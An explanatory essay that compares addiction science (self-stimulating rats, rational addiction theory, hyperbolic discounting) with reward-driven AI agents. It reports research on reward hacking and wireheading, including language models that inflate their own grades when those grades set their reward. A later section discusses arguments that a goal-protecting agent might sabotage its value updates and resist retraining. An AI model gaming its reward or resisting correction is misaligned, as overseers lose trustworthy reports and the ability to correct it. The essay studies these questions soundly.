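# What addiction science says about agents that compromise their other values for reward

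## What counts as addiction, and what would the same failure be in a learned agent?

Addiction is a pattern of behaviour in which a person keeps taking a drug or gambling even though it damages things they care about, such as their health, their work and their promises to other people. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have explained this pattern in competing ways, and several of their explanations are mathematical models of how an agent learns from rewards and chooses between them. Engineers build some artificial agents from closely related mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, a training process scores them, and the program becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. We can therefore ask, for both people and programs, under what conditions an agent gives up something it otherwise holds to in exchange for reward.

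### The rats of Olds and Milner

Part of this subject goes back to a misplaced electrode at McGill University in 1953. James Olds, a psychologist new to brain surgery, was aiming for a rat's midbrain, but the tip ended up well forward of it, according to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015). Olds switched on a weak current whenever the rat visited one spot, and the rat kept coming back. He and Peter Milner then let rats deliver the current to themselves, and published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954). For three hours, pressing a lever sent current into the rat's brain, and for the next thirty minutes the lever did nothing (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region above the hypothalamus, pressed frequently for long periods while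 the current was live. With electrodes at some other sites, rats avoided the lever, and at others the current made no difference.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, measured how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains. A rat whose pedal did nothing stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and about five times an hour or less after that. Rewarding current raised the rate to 200 or more an hour, and to around 5,000 with electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus. One rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. This persistence depended on where the electrode was. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for one hour a day, and only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal all day.

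Olds also measured how much shock rats would accept to stimulate their own brains. He let a rat stimulate itself three times at one lever, then made it cross an electrified grid to get three more stimulations at another, and raised the shock until the rat stopped crossing. Well-fed rats endured far more shock for stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours endured for food. In 1958 Olds judged the drive at least twice as strong as hunger in some cases. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (Olds, 1970) reports that rats took four times as much shock. The effect was clearly large, but I would not rely on either multiple.

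Hungry rats gave up food too. Olds allowed them 45 minutes a day in a box with a food pedal, which was enough to keep them healthy. Once he offered brain stimulation in the same box, they almost stopped eating and would have starved if the experimenters had not stepped in. AISafety.info repeats a popular version of the story in which some rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. According to The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), no rats died in the original 1950s experiments, though a 1971 study seemed to show self-starvation.

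Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in a 1969 story about people with such electrodes, and AI researchers adopted the word. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define wireheading as manipulating the apparatus that measures reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They treat it as a special case of reward hacking, which is getting high reward by actions the designers did not intend. In a well-known example from 2016, a program playing a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect bonus items and never finished the course. Under Africa and Ting's definition this is reward hacking but not wireheading, although The Next Web calls it wireheading, because the program exploited what the game scored without tampering with the scoring system.

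### What clinicians count as addiction

The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, lists eleven criteria for a substance use disorder, and a diagnosis requires at least two within a year. Some concern harm, such as failing at work or at home, or continuing to use a drug despite knowing it is causing illness. Others concern control, such as taking more than intended, craving the drug, or trying and failing to cut down. Tolerance and withdrawal are also criteria, but a person can be diagnosed without either.

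Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that withdrawal is not central to addiction, because cocaine is addictive despite causing only weak withdrawal, and people relapse months or years after detoxification. They see the core of addiction as "intense urges to take drugs even in the face of dire negative consequences", often alongside a sincere wish to quit. That wish is important because accepting serious harm for something one seeks, as a mountaineer does, is not enough to make someone an addict.

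A strong reward is not enough to produce addiction. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and note that many people who abuse drugs when young stop on their own by their thirties or forties. Olds's rats also differ from human addicts in how they behaved once the reward stopped. HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces an extract from a 1956 article in which Olds reports that the first rat to work the lever pressed about seven more times after the experimenter cut the current, then went to sleep, and that a single free shock started it pressing again.

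### How reinforcement learning works

A learned agent has a policy, the rule by which it turns what it observes into actions. As it acts, the training process produces a number, the reward signal, and uses it to strengthen or weaken the agent's behaviour. Because reward often arrives long after the action that earned it, many agents also learn a value estimate, written V: for each situation, a forecast of the reward still to come. A discount factor between 0 and 1, gamma, makes later reward count for less. Learning then runs on the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it got:

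delta = r + gamma V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the agent just received, V(now) is the estimate for the situation it is leaving, and V(next) is the estimate for the one it is entering. A positive delta raises V(now) and, in many designs, makes the agent more likely to repeat its last action, while a negative delta does the reverse.

Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 10. Gamma is 0.9, the trial ends with the juice, and each trial moves the estimate for the light by half of delta.

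- On the first trial V(light) is 0, so the juice produces delta = 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and V(light) rises to 5.
- On the second trial delta is 10 − 5 = 5, and V(light) rises to 7.5.
- After many trials V(light) is close to 10, and the juice produces a delta of almost nothing.
- The light now carries the surprise. It comes on at unpredictable moments, so the estimate just before it stays near 0, and its arrival produces delta = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9.
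- If the juice then fails to come, delta is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow much the same course. Before training, the neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the signal that came before the juice instead of at the juice itself. If the juice didn't arrive when expected, their firing dropped at that moment. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers could now use the same equation to describe learning in animals and machines. Because addictive drugs raise dopamine, the match also suggested that a drug might act directly on the learning signal, besides being a pleasant event to learn about. Researchers still disagree about what else dopamine does. Robinson and Berridge interpret the response to cues as a motivational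 pull, which they call "wanting".

Language models often learn by a similar but simpler rule. Africa and Ting used a method that keeps a running average of recent rewards and makes an answer more likely if its reward is above that average. An answer with a reward of 0.8 becomes more likely when the average is 0.6, but less likely once the average has risen to 0.9.

### Programs that control their own reward

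Africa and Ting used this method to test for wireheading in two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which did a task and then graded their own work. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but an outside measure set the reward. The prediction follows from a short proof. If an agent always gets a reward of 1 for giving itself full marks, and at most r_task, which is below 1, for honest work, then giving itself full marks is better by at least 1 − r_task in every situation, however heavily it discounts the future.

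The models behaved roughly as the proof predicts. On one-sentence summaries of news articles, Llama's self-awarded reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from outside and Llama did not grade itself, quality reached about 0.20. Some of the inflation was overconfidence, because grades on summaries exceeded quality by about 0.55 even when they did not set the reward. The gap was about 0.92 when they did, so control over the reward accounts for about 0.37 of it.

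A reward button can also keep an agent from learning its task, even when pressing the button is not the best way to earn reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in a small grid world to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agents had three artificial needs that grew with time, and they earned reward whenever a need fell. An extra action, the button, reset all the needs to zero. Relief cannot exceed the need an agent starts with, so an episode that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. Pressing the button once or twice and then finishing the task could earn at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked. Yet agents with the button learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

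These agents chose among their seven actions almost at random. They had failed to learn the task, so they had neither a learned craving for the button nor a commitment to give up, which makes them a poor match for Olds's starving rats. Africa and Ting's models are a closer match because training did change how they graded. But those models overgraded their summaries even when nothing depended on the grade, so they hardly began with a firm commitment to honest grading.

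### Three things called "reward"

Arguments about such cases often go wrong because "reward" has several meanings. It can mean the training signal (the number that adjusts behaviour), the pleasure of receiving something, or the thing an agent pursues. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980) use the last sense in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, where a reward is something for which the animal will work.

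Olds's press rates are evidence that his rats pursued the current. Later neuroscientists have suggested that it may have caused "wanting" with little or no "liking", the pleasure reaction when a reward arrives. In the 1950s, as Norgren notes, psychologists equated reinforcement with reward, and reward with pleasure, so it was natural to infer that the rats enjoyed the current. Olds wrote of his first rat's "excited and happy look", though he joked about how he could know.

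Sceptics at the time also suggested that the current merely agitated the rats, so that a large animal in a small box kept hitting a big pedal by accident, or that each shock left something like an itch that the next shock relieved. Olds tested both explanations with a maze. Rats made fewer errors from trial to trial, and they ran to the goal without errors in the morning, a full day after their last stimulation. Agitation or an itch from a recent shock can't explain that run. But the run doesn't show that the rats had the current in mind as a goal, because a high learned value for each correct turn would produce the same behaviour.

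The difference between a reward signal and a goal is even greater for a language model. Africa and Ting's training used the reward to calculate changes to the model's parameters, and a model can learn to act in ways that score well without representing the score. Experiments are needed to determine whether training also produces reward-seeking, meaning that the model chooses actions according to what it believes its grader rewards. The equation for delta has no term for pleasure.

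### What makes a value the agent's own

An addict may want a drug and also want to be rid of it, and saying that one of these desires betrays the addict's values means siding with the other. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a way to choose sides in a 1971 essay, which course notes from Pomona College outline. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one you act on. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug but has a second-order volition against acting on the craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he is moved by "a force other than his own". A second addict, the wanton, may have equally conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on. A third, the willing addict, is delighted with his craving.

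Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a higher-order desire is only one more desire, and asked why it should represent the person any more than other desires do. According to Peeters in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt conceded in reply that his earlier account of how a person commits to one desire had been "terribly obscure". The philosopher Greenspan, a former smoker, raises another difficulty from her own experience. She minded the ill effects of smoking but not the desire to smoke. She plainly valued her health, yet she does not fit the description of the unwilling addict.

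The part of Frankfurt's scheme that survives these objections is its distinction between controlling an action and owning it. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that the unwilling and the willing addict both lack control over taking the drug, but differ in whether taking it expresses who they are.

Nobody can yet look inside a learned agent and tell whether it has a second-order volition. A weaker, behavioural test is whether the agent acts on a rule in ordinary conditions, upholds it when no reward is at stake, and will give something up to protect it, like a smoker who gives her cigarettes to a friend. An agent could pass this test and still be a wanton in Frankfurt's sense. But passing is enough for it to have a commitment in the sense used here, which is a rule, promise or value that the agent normally acts on and that can conflict with getting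 more reward.

### Outweighed, bypassed or changed

Suppose that keeping a commitment is worth w to an agent, and that breaking it would bring an extra reward r.

r outweighs the commitment when the agent compares the two and finds r larger. Suppose a carpenter has promised his brother a Saturday but takes an emergency job that day at triple pay. He regrets letting his brother down but would do the same again. The theory of rational addiction, which the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, fits this case best. In their theory, a person weighs the drug's present benefits against its future harms and takes it when the benefits are greater.

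When a commitment is bypassed, the agent still values it as much as before, but that value, w, plays no part in the choice or comes in too late. For example, a woman has resolved to leave her phone alone at dinner, but when it buzzes she picks it up before she has thought about it. She would still say, as she would have before, that the dinner matters more. Incentive sensitization is the theory that fits this case most naturally. Robinson and Berridge hold that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use lastingly increases "wanting", which drug cues trigger in bursts, sometimes without conscious craving. The unwilling addict is another example of a bypassed commitment.

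Learning can also change the commitment by lowering w itself. Suppose a young doctor refuses lunches from drug companies. Then she accepts one, and later a few more, all pleasant and without any visible penalty. Five years later she no longer sees any reason to refuse them, though she never weighed her old rule at its full strength and decided against it. The theories that best fit this case are learning theories such as David Redish's 2004 model, in which a drug distorts the prediction error and so inflates what the person learns to expect from it.

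Philosophers use "weakness of will" for action against one's own better judgment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*. The carpenter is not weak-willed, and the woman with the phone arguably is. It is harder to classify a man who decides in the morning not to drink, judges in the bar that a drink is worth it, and regrets it the next day. At the moment of choice r exceeds w, so the drink outweighs the resolution, but he rejects that valuation at almost every other hour. The standard model of such reversals is hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones.

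Observation can help tell the cases apart. Making the reward harder or more painful to get should, at some definite point, restore an outweighed commitment. A strong enough shock kept Olds's rats off the grid, which puts them closer to the carpenter than their reputation suggests, though this isn't proof, because such a shock might also stop an impulse. Removing the cue should restore a bypassed commitment without any added deterrent, as when the woman leaves her phone in another room. A changed commitment should stay changed after both the cue and the reward are gone, until new learning alters it again. The same person can fail in more than one of these ways. A smoker may start because he judges the pleasure worth the risk, and twenty years later light up on impulse even though he no longer thinks so.

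## Can it be rational to become addicted?

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) models a smoker who correctly foresees everything cigarettes will do to him, including how much more he will want them later, and judges the pleasure worth the risk. He may still end up addicted. Becker and Murphy claimed that most real addictions, even strong ones, are like this. By "rational" they meant only that a person follows one consistent plan to get as much utility (satisfaction, measured on a single scale) as possible over a lifetime. Someone who cares very little about the future can meet that definition.

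### How past use enters the model

A person's utility at any moment is u(c, S, y). Here c is how much of the drug the person consumes, y is everything else they consume, and S is a stock that past use has built up. The stock grows with use and fades at a rate d:

change in S = c − d × S

The person adds up utility over a lifetime, discounting later utility at a constant rate σ, and chooses the best plan that their wealth and earnings allow.

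With a harmful drug, a larger stock of past use makes life worse but can also make the next dose more valuable. Suppose an evening is worth 10 to a non-smoker without a cigarette and 11 with one. After years of smoking, the same evening might be worth 4 without a cigarette and 8 with one. Both values are lower than before, but the cigarette now adds 4 instead of 1.

This doesn't guarantee that a foresighted person will smoke more, because he also sees that each cigarette adds to a stock that is already hurting him. He smokes more as his stock grows only if

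(σ + 2d) × a_cs > −a_ss

- a_cs is the amount by which an extra unit of stock raises the benefit of consuming a little more now.
- a_ss is a negative number that measures how quickly the harm from each further unit of stock grows as the stock gets larger, including harm to earnings. The minus sign makes the right-hand side positive.
- σ is the discount rate. A high σ means that future harm counts for little today.
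- d is the rate of decay. A high d means that today's dose does its harm for a shorter time.

Becker and Murphy call this condition adjacent complementarity, and a good is potentially addictive for a person when the condition holds. With a_cs = 1, −a_ss = 0.8 and d = 0.3, the left side is 0.65 for a patient person with σ = 0.05. That is less than 0.8, so past use reduces present use. For an impatient person with σ = 0.25, the left side is 0.85, so the same drug is potentially addictive. Impatience makes the condition easier to meet but is not necessary, since the condition would hold even with σ = 0 if −a_ss were 0.5.

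For a strong addiction, the left side must exceed a higher threshold, −a_ss − d(σ + d) × a_cc, where a_cc is another negative number that measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls off at a given moment. Above this threshold, the level of use at which a person could hold steady becomes a tipping point.

### A threshold, worked through

Suppose that half the stock survives from one period to the next, so that next stock = 0.5 S + c, and that a person's best plan is to consume c = 0.7 S − 2, or nothing when that is negative. The stock stays constant at S = 10, where consumption of 5 exactly replaces what fades. Two people who start on either side of 10 move apart:

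| Period | Stock, starting at 9 | Consumption | Stock, starting at 11 | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 11.0 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 16.2 | 9.3 |

Each extra unit of stock adds 0.7 to consumption while only 0.5 fades, so the distance from 10 grows by a fifth every period. The first person stops in period 11. The second would keep increasing consumption forever under this simple rule, but Becker and Murphy also describe a version in which complementarity weakens at high stocks and consumption settles at a high level. Few people then use a little for long. Becker and Murphy give the examples of cigarettes and cocaine, which most people either avoid or use a lot.

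A temporary event can therefore have permanent effects. If a bad year adds 2 to the stock of the person at 9, their stock starts climbing and keeps climbing after the year ends. Becker and Murphy suggest that this is how some soldiers became addicted to heroin in Vietnam, though they acknowledge that most addicted veterans stopped after coming home.

The threshold also explains why a lasting price rise can reduce consumption only slightly at first but much more over time. Suppose a tax lowers consumption by 0.3 at every level of stock, which moves the threshold from 10 to 11.5. A person with a stock of 11 cuts consumption from 5.7 to 5.4, a fall of about 5 per cent. But they are now below the threshold, so their consumption keeps falling. After ten periods they consume 3.6, whereas without the tax they would have reached 9.3. If the tax lasts only one period, their stock falls to 10.9, which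 is still above the old threshold of 10, so their use starts to climb again.

Becker and Murphy conclude that strong addictions end only when the user stops abruptly. This follows when complementarity between past and present use is so strong that moderate use is never the best plan. Suppose a smoker consumes 7 units whenever his stock of past consumption is above some critical level, and nothing when it is below. His stock settles at 14. If a health scare raises the critical level from 13 to 15, his stock is now below it, and he drops from 7 to nothing at once. A cigarette today is worth a lot to him only if he smokes many others, so once he plans to stop he has little reason to taper off. He accepts a large loss now for a larger gain later, so the model can explain quitting "cold turkey" without assuming weakness of will.

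### Do smokers look ahead?

If people form habits without looking ahead, past prices affect how much they smoke today, but an expected price rise next year should make no difference until it arrives. In Becker and Murphy's model, the expected rise should reduce smoking now, because smoking today makes smoking next year more rewarding, and a person who expects to smoke less next year gains less from that.

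Becker and Murphy's evidence for foresight came mostly from health warnings. They cite estimates that cigarette consumption per person fell by 34 per cent in the eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although the worst harms were decades away for them. These falls are hard to reconcile with the view that most smokers ignore the future, but they don't show that smokers plan as precisely as the model assumes.

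*An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1994) tested the prediction about prices with cigarette sales in US states from 1955 to 1985. Current consumption was lower when future prices were higher, as the model predicts, and the long-run response to price was almost twice the short-run response.

Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 1997 and got similar results, but found them fragile. Smokers could hardly have known the next year's taxes, since states had enacted only 8 of 160 tax changes at least a year ahead. When Gruber and Koszegi allowed each state its own trend, the effect of future prices shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps smoking was already declining in some states, and their governments or the tobacco companies raised prices in response.

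They then devised a better test. State legislatures often pass a cigarette tax some months before it takes effect, so smokers can know about it before they have to pay it. Gruber and Koszegi compared smoking before and after such taxes were passed, using US birth records from 1989 to 1996, which show whether the mother smokes and how much. The records covered roughly four million births a year, enough to track smoking by state and month. Mothers smoked less after a tax was passed but before it took effect, and the effect was still about 80 per cent as large after allowing for state trends. Cigarette sales, by contrast, rose before the taxes took effect, because people stocked up. In California, monthly sales rose from 6.68 packs per person to 8.71 just before a tax rise in January 1989.

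I think this is fairly good evidence that some smokers look ahead, although new mothers are an unusual group. It isn't evidence that smokers follow a consistent plan. Gruber and Koszegi built a second model, in which smokers have time-inconsistent preferences and so may not carry out their own plans to quit. Its predictions about prices were so similar to the first model's that they couldn't tell the two apart with their data. But the policy implications differ considerably. Even modest inconsistency raised their estimate of the best cigarette tax by at least a dollar a pack, because the tax would then protect smokers from themselves.

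Smokers' predictions about their own smoking fit the second model better. Gruber and Koszegi cite a survey of American high-school seniors who smoked, in which 56 per cent said they would not be smoking five years later. Only 31 per cent of that group had quit. Among those smoking more than a pack a day, expectations had almost no predictive value. Five years later, 74 per cent of those who expected to have stopped were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of those who expected to continue.

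### Is milk addictive?

The standard test for rational addiction estimates how this year's consumption depends on last year's and next year's. Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied it to Canadian data on foods that nobody considers addictive. Milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive, and milk more so than cigarettes. If consumption changes slowly for any reason, it will be similar in all three years, which can look like planning. Their simulations produced the same kind of false positive, and they concluded that it will often be impossible to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence with such data.

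*Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (Dragone and Raggi, 2020) defended the theory with a different test, which replaced next year's consumption with next year's price in the equation. In simulations of this test, persistent consumption did not produce false evidence of foresight. When the test was applied to the same Canadian data, only cigarettes passed.

That answers part of the objection, but less firmly than it first appears. In Dragone and Raggi's estimates, a 1 per cent rise in next year's price was associated with a 0.14 per cent fall in cigarette consumption now, with a standard error of 0.015. The estimate for milk was about twice as large and in the opposite direction, but its standard error was 0.169, so it was not statistically significant. Their test counts an effect in either direction as forward-looking, since people might stock up before a price rise. Milk would therefore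 have counted as forward-looking too if the same estimate had been precise enough.

### Regret, and a theory that can fit almost anything

Many addicts wish they had never started, which seems odd if they were carrying out their best plan. Becker and Murphy reply that their model doesn't imply that addicts are happy. They argue that people often take up a drug because of a divorce or a death, and would be even unhappier if someone took the drug away. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will make the change when they find a way to do it whose long-term benefits exceed the short-term costs.

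*Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1995) gave a better account of regret by dropping the assumption that people know what a drug will do to them. In its model, the drug harms some people more than others, and a person finds out only by using it. Suppose trying it is worth 1 to everyone, but one person in ten will become addicted and lose 8. For someone who knows only these odds, trying it is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on average, so it is rational to try. The unlucky tenth person will regret it, as one might regret losing a sensible bet. Orphanides and Zervos note that people who are prone to addiction but believe "it could not happen to them" run the greatest risk.

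This explains regret about starting much better than it explains repeated relapse. According to Gruber and Koszegi, the average American smoker tried to quit about once every eight and a half months, and 54 per cent of serious attempts failed within a week. They doubt that smokers learn so slowly how hard it is to quit.

The economist Ole Rogeberg rejected the whole approach in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004). He points out that the people in these models plan their consumption of every good, moment by moment, for the rest of their lives. He also argues that matching the behaviour of addicts is a weak achievement, because economists can choose preferences and beliefs that produce the match. Versions of the theory have produced consumption that rises, falls, cycles, stops suddenly and even varies chaotically.

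Economists often defend unrealistic assumptions by arguing that a model only needs to predict well, and that people can be treated as if they made its calculations. Rogeberg accepts that such a model may be useful for prediction. But Becker and Murphy also claim to explain addiction and to say what would make addicts worse off, and for those claims it matters whether people really face and solve the problem in the model. I think he is right. A smoker who cuts down after a tax announcement may be following a lifetime plan, or may just have decided that now is a good time to quit.

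*A defence of absurd theories in economics* (Rogeberg and Nordberg, 2005) accepts that even bizarre assumptions can be a convenient way to summarize facts, provided economists draw only the conclusions that those facts support. Researchers in the field seem to share some of Rogeberg's doubts. In *Rational addiction theory*, a survey of academics who had written about the theory, most respondents called the literature a success, but most also thought the empirical evidence was weak.

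### Why the model contains no betrayal

Becker and Murphy hold the utility function u fixed for life. When an addict breaks a promise he would have kept as a beginner, only S, his stock of past consumption, has changed, and he took that change into account when he started using the drug. So in their model, a drug can outweigh a commitment but cannot bypass or change it.

Whether addiction can be rational depends partly on how we describe the addict's preferences. A father might skip a night's drinking for his daughter's recital when his stock of past drinking is 2, but not when it is 14. One economist could say he has stable preferences over drink, recitals and the stock. Another could say he has stopped caring about recitals. Both descriptions fit what he does on the two nights.

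Becker and Murphy insist that the difference is more than a matter of wording, because in rival theories a sober self tries to restrain an addicted self, while their addict follows one plan throughout. That suggests looking at what the father wanted when his stock was still 2. Their model fits him if he foresaw the missed recitals and accepted them, but not if he would have paid to prevent them.

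### Would a foresighted agent refuse the first dose?

An agent that can foresee a change in its own values has to score possible futures by some set of values, and which set it uses can determine what it chooses. Suppose an agent gives 10 points to keeping its promises and 1 point to a drug, and knows that a single dose will swap those scores. It will go on keeping its promises if it refuses the dose, but will break them to get the drug if it accepts.

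If the agent scores each future by the values it would hold at the time, both are worth 10, so any small pleasure from the first dose is enough to make it take the drug. If it uses its present values, the future with the promises is worth 10 and the future with the drug is worth 1, so it refuses. Becker and Murphy's smoker is closer to the first kind of agent. He weighs the satisfaction he will get from cigarettes once he is addicted against the damage to his health and earnings, but he doesn't treat a change in what he cares about as bad in itself.

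The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most goal-directed systems would protect their goals from alteration, because a future self with other goals would no longer pursue the present ones. His argument applies only to agents that plan and can recognise a threat to their goals before those goals change.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes describes how a learned agent might meet those conditions. He considers agents that learn a model of the world and a value estimate, then choose the plans with the highest estimated value. These agents can find out how much reward an action brings only by taking it and receiving the reward. Such an agent generally pursues things it already estimates to be valuable, such as food or a finished task, and these need not include the reward signal itself.

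The agent is then protected because it uses its old estimate to decide whether to take the first dose. That dose may produce a huge prediction error and change the estimate, but only after the agent has taken it. In the same way, a person can learn exactly how heroin acts on the brain without coming to crave it. But not everyone who avoids heroin is evidence for this mechanism, since many people avoid it because they fear overdose, arrest or their parents' reaction.

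Byrnes gives another reason why an agent can know about its reward signal without wanting it. A child learns that sweets are rewarding, and years later learns that certain signals in her brain accompany the pleasure. By then she already expects the reward from sweets, so there is little prediction error left to make the brain signals attractive. Byrnes thinks an agent may still acquire a weak drive to wirehead, wanting more reward when other things are equal, but he considers it less likely that the agent will come to care only about reward.

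### When the protection fails

The argument covers only a deliberate first dose. Many reinforcement-learning programs try actions at random, especially early in training, so they may take the first dose without deciding to. Suppose an agent values keeping a rule at 4 and estimates the value of pressing a reward button at 0, so it has no reason to press. If it presses once by accident and gets a reward of 10, and learning moves its estimate halfway to 10, it will value pressing at 5 and still value the rule at 4. It can then deliberately choose the button over the rule, even though it never had the chance to reject a plan to change its values.

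An agent may also fail to see the danger. Orphanides and Zervos's unlucky users misjudged the risk they were taking, and an agent can make the same mistake if it underestimates how much a reward will change it. Gradual change is even harder to guard against. The doctor who accepted one lunch from a drug company would probably have refused a pill that made her indifferent to such gifts, but no single lunch seemed likely to have that effect.

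An agent may not mind some changes to its values. Byrnes says he would be content to find one day that he preferred strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but not that he had gradually stopped loving his children. The protection therefore covers only the values the agent wants its future self to keep. It also does not help an agent that already wants reward for its own sake, because a dose that is expected to bring more reward serves that agent's present values.

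Drug use can also weaken foresight. *Myopia and Addictive Behaviour* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1998) proposes a model in which the more of a drug people have consumed, the more heavily they discount the future. Someone might refuse a tenth dose if it were offered on the first day but accept it when the time comes, because by then they give less weight to the later harm.

Goal protection in a machine can be harmful as well as useful. Byrnes expects an agent of this kind to try to sabotage the process that updates its values unless its designers manage to make it endorse being corrected. An agent that refuses a drug to protect its honesty might also resist retraining to protect a mistaken value. If a dose does change its values completely, the agent then has reason to refuse the cure, because the cure would undo its new values. But many human addicts sincerely want to be cured, which suggests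 that the drug has left at least some of their old values in place.

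## Why do resolutions fail when the reward is near?

Becker and Murphy's smoker can carry out one plan for life because he discounts the future at a constant rate. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) had earlier imagined a person who makes the best plan for spending a fixed stock of wealth, giving less weight to a pleasure the further off it is. The person learns nothing new but is free to reconsider later. Strotz proved that this person can be relied on to keep to the plan only if he discounts at a constant rate, meaning that the weight falls by the same proportion with every year of delay.

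Suppose that in 1956 someone decides how to divide his money between 1957 and 1958. If he discounts the future at a constant rate, he will still want to follow his plan when 1957 comes. But if he gives extra weight to whatever year he is living in, he will want to spend more in 1957 than he had planned, even though his tastes and information haven't changed.

Strotz supposed that most people are born with a bias of this kind and learn to overcome it. He wrote before the experiments were done, and his evidence was anecdotal. He pointed to resolutions that always start next month, and to the US Army's practice of giving volunteers a furlough as soon as they enlisted.

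### How a preference reverses

In 1987 the psychologist James Mazur proposed a formula for the value of a delayed reward that researchers still use:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the agent discounts. This is called hyperbolic discounting because the curve is a hyperbola. Suppose k is 1 per day and an agent can choose between a reward of 50 on one day and a reward of 100 three days later.

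| Days until the 50 | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 100 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 | 100 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | neither |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 |

From ten days away, the agent resolves to wait for the larger reward of 100. Two days before the smaller reward of 50 arrives, the agent starts to prefer that one instead. Over those last two days, the value it places on the 50 triples, while the value it places on the 100 rises by only half.

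Under exponential discounting, a reward's value is multiplied by a constant factor g for each day of delay, and the agent's preference never flips. The 100 always arrives three days after the 50, so it is always worth 2 × g³ times as much. That ratio is 1.46 when g = 0.9, so the agent prefers the 100 at every distance, and 0.69 when g = 0.7, so it always prefers the 50.

In this example, the hyperbolic agent switches to preferring the 50 at 3 − 1/k days before it arrives. If k is 0.5, the switch comes one day ahead, and if k is below a third, it never comes. A larger k makes the agent switch earlier, but the agent always prefers the 100 when both rewards are more than three days away. Even a very impatient hyperbolic agent therefore resolves to wait for the 100 and later breaks that resolution, whereas a very impatient exponential agent never resolves to wait.

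Ainslie's *Specious reward* (1975) built a theory of impulsiveness on curves of this shape. Ainslie and Herrnstein's *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (1981) tested six pigeons for the reversal. Pecking one key gave a bird two seconds of access to grain after a delay, and pecking the other gave four seconds of access after a delay four seconds longer. When the shorter delay was almost nothing, all six birds chose the smaller meal. As the experimenters lengthened both delays equally, all six switched to the larger meal before the shorter delay reached eight seconds. When they shortened the delays again, four birds went back to the smaller meal and two stayed with the larger.

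### Knowing that one will give in

Economists often use a simpler formula, called quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting, which Laibson applied to saving in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). An immediate reward counts in full, and a reward t periods away is multiplied by β × δ^t, where β and δ are both below 1. The δ^t term is ordinary exponential discounting, and β is a single penalty on every reward that isn't immediate.

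With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9 per day, 100 in three days is worth 43.7, so the agent takes 50 now. One day earlier, the 50 is worth 27 and the 100 is worth 39.4, so the agent prefers to wait. The agent is tempted only when the smaller reward is available immediately, so even a short enforced delay removes the temptation. In Laibson's model, consumers can protect their savings by holding an asset that they must decide to sell one period before they receive the money. When they make that decision, all the spending the money could pay for is in the future, so β reduces all of it equally and does not affect the comparison.

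The theory also needs an assumption about whether agents foresee their own reversals. In 1999 the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin compared naive agents, who expect to keep to their present plans, with sophisticated agents, who correctly predict that they won't. In one of their examples, a person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 can see one film in the next four weeks. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order.

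- The naive person skips the first two films because she expects to see the last one, which is worth 6.5 to her in advance. In the third week, 8 now beats 6.5 later, so she gives in and gets 8.
- The sophisticated person knows that she would give in in the third week. In the second week she would therefore be comparing 5 now with half of 8, and would take the 5. Knowing that too, in the first week she compares 3 now with half of 5. She takes the first film and gets 3.

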